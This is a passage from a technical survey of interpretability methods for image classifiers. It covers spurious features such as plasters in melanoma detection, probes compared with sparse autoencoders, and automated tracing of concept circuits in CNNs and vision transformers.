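In the medical example, the researchers applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. They started with a list of signs that dermatologists use and misleading features that earlier studies had reported, including rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They found neurons for all three. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", which is alarming because a plaster is not evidence about the mole beside it.

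Removing 40 of the layer's 512 neurons slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures but barely reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. Retraining on pictures with artefacts pasted in at random worked much better. The labelled neurons evidently carried only part of the information, so deleting the neurons that reveal a fault may not remove it.

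*S²COPE* (2026) reports a less guided discovery in skin images, where coloured calibration patches often appear beside harmless moles. Its concept generator produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without being given the names of artefacts. After the researchers used these concepts to filter the training data, adding a patch caused the classifier to miss 59.9% of melanomas, down from 74.9%. However, they used labels for the patches to choose which concepts to filter, so the final step still depended on knowing the fault.

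Sparse autoencoders can also provide a starting point without a predefined list of concepts. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined the examples that most strongly activated each learned feature in an object detector, and found a feature that responded to hands. The detector sometimes reported a knife or a phone in a hand that held neither.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the step of suspecting a fault by looking for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it. It gives "freight car" and "hummingbird" as examples of classes with such faults. The method needs pictures free of the bias, since a tag that appears on every picture of a class would not count as rare.

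### Probes and sparse autoencoders in language models

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on language models. They tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request unlike the training examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise a chosen property, much like the classifier behind a CAV. The autoencoders did worse, while the probes performed very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

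*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many classification tasks. It also tested harder conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as few or badly labelled examples. On average, classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every setting.

Both studies mostly tested properties that someone had already named, which is where a probe should have the advantage. For this reason, one commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* said that the results matter little to anyone who wants autoencoders only for discovering features. The commenter still found the results discouraging, having hoped that the features would be useful more widely.

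The defence is reasonable, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* weakens it. Autoencoder features had seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, faults an auditor might not suspect. The researchers got similar results on the same problems with simpler methods.

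## Tracing connections between named concepts automatically

Network dissection and concept activation vectors do not show how concepts are connected, and tracing those connections by hand is slow. Several groups have tried to automate the tracing with programs that draw a graph in which the nodes are concepts or units and each edge is a measured influence of one on another. The methods differ in what they count as a node and how they measure influence, and these choices limit what a graph can explain.

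### The Visual Concept Connectome

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) extends TCAV to test a concept's effect on another concept instead of on a class score. The user supplies a trained network and about 50 pictures of one class, and chooses the layers. The program finds the concepts itself, much as ACE does for a single layer.

The method starts at the last chosen layer and divides each picture into regions by grouping neighbouring positions with similar activations. It then subdivides each region using the activations of the layer before, and repeats this down to the earliest layer. In a ResNet-50, the regions cover about 4% of the picture on average at the first of four layers and 48% at the last.

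To turn regions into concepts, the program blanks out everything outside each region, runs the resulting picture through the network up to the layer the region came from, and averages the activations over all positions. A clustering algorithm then sorts each layer's regions into 25 groups, and the program drops groups with too few pictures. Each remaining group is a concept, and its centre *q* is the average activation vector of its regions.

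For an edge, the program trains a CAV *v* for the earlier concept. It then takes each region *x* of the later concept and checks whether a small step along *v* brings the later layer's activations closer to the centre:

*S*(*x*) = −∇‖*h*(*f*(*x*)) − *q*‖ · *v*,

where *f*(*x*) is the earlier layer's activations and *h* is the part of the network between the two layers. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its explanation requires one.) The edge weight is the share of regions for which *S*(*x*) is positive. As in TCAV, a significance test removes weights that random pictures could explain.

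Suppose the later layer outputs a single number, and three regions showing "wheel on a road" have values of 2, 3 and 7, so their centre is 4. A small step along the "wheel" CAV raises all three values. The regions at 2 and 3 move closer to the centre and the region at 7 moves away, so the edge weight is 2/3.

A concept with a strong influence could still have a weight near 0.5, the value for no effect. The centre is the average of the same regions, so if they spread evenly around it, a step in any fixed direction moves about half of them closer and half away. The average weights in a ResNet-50 are consistent with this problem. They are 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 between the chosen layers, compared with 0.92 for the final edges to the class score, which use ordinary TCAV. These averages don't prove that the weights are uninformative, because strong edges above and below 0.5 can cancel out, but the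 weights need careful testing.

#### A circuit for jays

One of the published graphs covers three layers of GoogLeNet for the class "jay". The earliest layer, conv3, has concepts for colours and parts of birds. These feed four concepts in the middle layer, inception4c: green leaves, tree branches and two kinds of bird part. The last layer, inception5b, has one concept for blue jays, one for other jays and two for backgrounds. The jay concepts draw on leaves, branches and bird parts, while the background concepts draw only on leaves and branches. Both the jay and background concepts have strong edges to the class score.

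The graph suggests that the network uses foliage as evidence for a jay, which would matter to anyone using it to recognise jays in a museum. But the program produces only clusters and numbers, and people named the clusters after looking at the regions in each one.

Across ten classes and every layer of three networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 around a third of the way through the network. It fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background.

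#### Tests of the nodes and edges

To test the nodes, Kowal and colleagues subtracted a randomly chosen concept from the activations at each of four layers. Accuracy across 50 ImageNet classes fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts affect the networks' predictions.

The test of the edges is weaker. The researchers averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class, then ran only that concept's regions through the network and added up the class scores. The two figures were positively correlated. But late concepts have larger regions, which probably give higher class scores anyway, and they are also next to the strong final edges. A correlation across layers could therefore appear even if the edges between hidden layers were meaningless.

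Kowal and colleagues also used their graphs to examine an image of a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the background and a folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. The hood may have caused the error, though confirming this would require removing it from the image and running the network again.

### Circuits from example pictures

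Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, keep the network's own units as nodes. The user specifies a concept with example pictures and chooses the layers and a number *k* of units per layer. For every pair of units in neighbouring layers, the program computes

attribution(*m* → *n*) = average over pictures of |*a*ₘ| × ∂‖*a*ₙ‖/∂*a*ₘ,

where *a*ₘ is the earlier unit's activation and ‖*a*ₙ‖ is the overall size of the later unit's activation map. An earlier unit gets a high attribution only if it is active on these pictures and the later unit is sensitive to it. Here are three invented units that connect to the same later unit:

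| Earlier unit | Activation | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Someone who looked only at activations would pick B, and someone who looked only at weights would probably pick C. The attribution picks A.

The program starts with the *k* units in the first layer that have the largest total attribution to the next layer. In each later layer, it picks the *k* units that receive the most attribution from those already chosen. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, reselecting units by their attributions to and from the current selection, until it stops changing.

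#### The car circuit

In the car circuit traced by hand in *Zoom In*, three units in InceptionV1's mixed4b layer detect wheels, windows and car bodies, and feed a car detector in mixed4c. Rajaram and colleagues gave their program 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and had it select five units in each of three layers. It selected all four units from the hand-traced circuit, plus others that also responded to cars. Five units picked at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three from the circuit about once in two million tries.

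This is a success, but only in identifying which units belong to the circuit. The circuit read by hand also includes the grids of weights that specify where windows, wheels and car bodies should be relative to one another. An attribution reduces each grid to one number, so it can't distinguish a detector for properly arranged cars from one that responds to car parts in any arrangement.

#### Removing a concept from the network

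For a stricter test, the researchers retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer. They paired ten objects to make 20 classes. They found a circuit for each object from 25 example pictures, then blocked it by setting its units in the first layer to zero and letting the change reach only the circuit's own units in the next layer.

Blocking these circuits reduced accuracy on classes containing the object much more than blocking the most active units did. Blocking random units, or the units with the largest weights, had almost no effect. With the sports-car circuit blocked, the network was about equally likely to assign a picture of a sports car and a loafer to any of the classes that included a loafer. It could still recognize the loafer but not the sports car, which is good evidence that the circuit carries the sports-car concept specifically.

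The researchers also tested CLIP on pictures of traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them. Removing a circuit for written text raised CLIP's accuracy at naming the light's colour from 3% to 87%. Guessing between the two possible colours would give 50%, so CLIP must have kept most of its ability to see the light. The 87% may be slightly optimistic because it comes from a sweep over layers and circuit sizes.

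### Pruning and relevance

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, start from one unit and remove the connections that matter least to its response. Each connection is a kernel, the small grid of weights from one unit to another. A program scores each kernel by multiplying its output by the slope of the target unit's response, keeps the highest-scoring kernels and sets the rest to zero, with no retraining.

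Unit conv3:56 in AlexNet's third layer depends on 12,864 kernels. A circuit of 13 kernels, few enough for a person to inspect, produced activations that correlated closely with the unit's over 2,000 images. These kernels mostly detect a magenta dot to the right of centre, a much simpler pattern than the unit's feature visualization suggests.

Hamblin and colleagues also used pruning to extract two circuits for a unit that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders, one for each meaning. The circuits shared most of their first layer but diverged in later layers, and with further pruning each stopped responding to the other's images. When they instead split the same pictures at random, the two circuits were nearly identical. The unit therefore seems to compute its two meanings separately rather than detect a property that terriers and cylinders share. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025)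 extend the approach to the network's output categories in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation, which works on one image at a time. The method passes an output score backwards through the network. Each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 5 and gets 60% of its input from a unit that detects feathers, the feather unit receives 3. The user can restrict the calculation to paths through one unit to see which inputs that unit draws on.

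In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues traced a filter that responds to animals on branches. For one picture of a bee-eater, a kind of bird, the relevance came from units for feathers, threads or fur together with units for horizontal structures. Another picture could activate the same filter by a different path. What a trace shows also depends on where it starts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the method to a convolutional network for DNA. It starts from the output to see what a unit contributes to a prediction, and from the unit's own activation to see what the unit detects in general.

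#### Splitting units by their inputs

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) uses a similar calculation to separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. For each of the 100 pictures that activate the unit most, it lists how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the activation. A clustering algorithm then divides these lists into groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. In a ResNet-50, this separated one unit's responses to lipsticks from its responses to boars.

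Contributions suit this better than plain activations, which also reflect things unrelated to the unit. For a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon, two pictures can have very different activations because one contains a boat and the other an airplane, even though the unit responds to the same thing in both.

Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups by the similarity of their images' CLIP embeddings. By that measure, their method did better than clustering activations. They did not ask people to judge the groups, or test whether the virtual units could replace the original unit in the network. They also fixed the number of groups in advance, usually at two, so the method would split even a unit that responds to only one concept.

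#### Several circuits for one picture

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) looks for a separate circuit for each concept in a picture. The method starts from units whose activation for that picture ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. It connects a unit to one in the next layer if setting the first to zero noticeably reduces the second's activation and the two share enough of their most activating pictures. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

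The second test makes circuits easier to read, but it can exclude real connections. For example, a wheel unit that responds most strongly to bicycles may share no top pictures with a car unit that depends on it. The test is therefore biased against circuits that combine different parts into something new, as the car circuit does.

### Newer circuits in transformers

Work from 2026 mostly concerns vision transformers. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* uses transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce the output of part of a transformer from its input. Their learned features become the nodes. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

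*ŵ*(*s* → *t*) = P(*s* and *t* both active) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *w* is the weight that connects them through the transcoder. A weight of 2 between features that are active together in 1% of cases gives an edge of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between features active together in 20% gives 0.1. The correction discounts large weights that the model rarely uses. For one picture of a school bus, a circuit in CLIP ran from colours and textures to wheels and windows, and then to vehicles.

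Attribution graphs for language models have the same form, with learned features as nodes and measured influence as edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds them for a model that handles pictures and text, and adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses the transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks (small fully connected networks) as nodes instead of named concepts. The method runs the model on each picture and on a copy with the object painted out, then replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the copy. If the class score hardly changes, the method leaves that connection out of the circuit.

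Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to apply the approach to InceptionV1 again. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* computes the connection between two learned directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ as *d*₁*Wd*₂ᵀ, where *W* is the network's actual weights. One of its circuits combines features for left-facing and right-facing animals into a feature for animal faces. The circuit's resemblance to the hand-read dog-head circuit is reassuring, but it isn't a systematic comparison.

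### Removing a circuit and running it alone

Two of these studies removed the parts their methods had selected and compared the effect with removing random parts. The figures for Granular Concept Circuits are average class scores, so the drops are differences in score, although the text gives them as percentage points. The figures for the transformer circuits are accuracies after replacing the ten most important features with their averages.

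| Model and measure | Intact | Selected parts removed | Random parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class score (Kwon and colleagues) | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 |
| CLIP, accuracy (*"World Knowledge" in the Weights*) | 60% | 22% | 66% |
| DINO, accuracy (same study) | 76% | 62% | 73% |
| Supervised transformer, accuracy (same study) | 70% | 44% | 66% |

The selected parts clearly matter more than random ones. But removing random parts raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, so the smaller differences, such as DINO's, deserve some caution.

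The pruned circuits come closer to showing that a circuit is sufficient, because they run without the other connections. In a version of AlexNet trained to have sparse weights, circuits with half of the relevant kernels had a correlation above 0.99 with the original for all 896 units tested. With fewer kernels, the results varied widely between units. The test is easier than it sounds, because Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlation on the same pictures they had used to choose the kernels, and because a circuit can correlate perfectly with a unit even if its activations are half as large.

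Żukowska and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for circuits with fewer than 10% of a transformer's connections, about ten times sparser than the best competing method. This is the strongest result of its kind, but each circuit is tested only on pictures of its target class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would score perfectly on zebras. The connections outside the circuit also carry signals from copies of the pictures with the original background, so the circuit cannot reveal that a network relies on the background, which is a serious omission for an auditor looking for unexpected faults.

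Their circuits do allow useful interventions. Suppressing a circuit for misleading text reduced the success of attacks with large lettering from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

The car circuit seems to be the only direct check against work done by hand in vision, and it covers four units. Curve detectors would be a much better test because researchers know their circuit in far more detail, including its negative weights.

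### What automation saves and what it inherits

The Visual Concept Connectome is much faster than the curve study, which took months. On one graphics card, it takes about 15 minutes to cover four layers for one class and 36 hours to cover all layers. But someone still has to interpret the nodes, and a graph with ten concepts at each of 13 layers has 130 nodes for a single class.

Most of those interpretations rest on strongly activating pictures or typical regions, so they are subject to the same errors as unit labels. A graph can make these errors worse because each explanation is a chain of concepts. If each name has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of four concepts has only a 41% chance of being right throughout. People may not notice the errors, since a circuit can look sensible even if the network doesn't compute what the names suggest. In a study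 by Kwon and colleagues, more than 90% of 33 participants found the connections appropriate, but their judgments don't establish what the network computes.

Granular Concept Circuits sets negative influences to zero, and the method of Rajaram and colleagues picks the largest positive attributions, so both tend to leave out inhibitory edges. The dog-head and curve circuits both rely on negative weights, so a graph without those edges could include all the right units and still misrepresent how they work.

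Circuits also depend on the example pictures used to find them. When Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for the same class from different samples, the overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.6 have 75 in common. They think the model has several partly redundant ways to do the same job. This is plausible, but it means that each circuit is only one of several possible explanations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses this by guaranteeing that decisions about which components belong to a circuit stay the same under limited changes to the example set.

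For now, these methods are most useful for deciding which weights a person should read, as with the 13 kernels of conv3:56.
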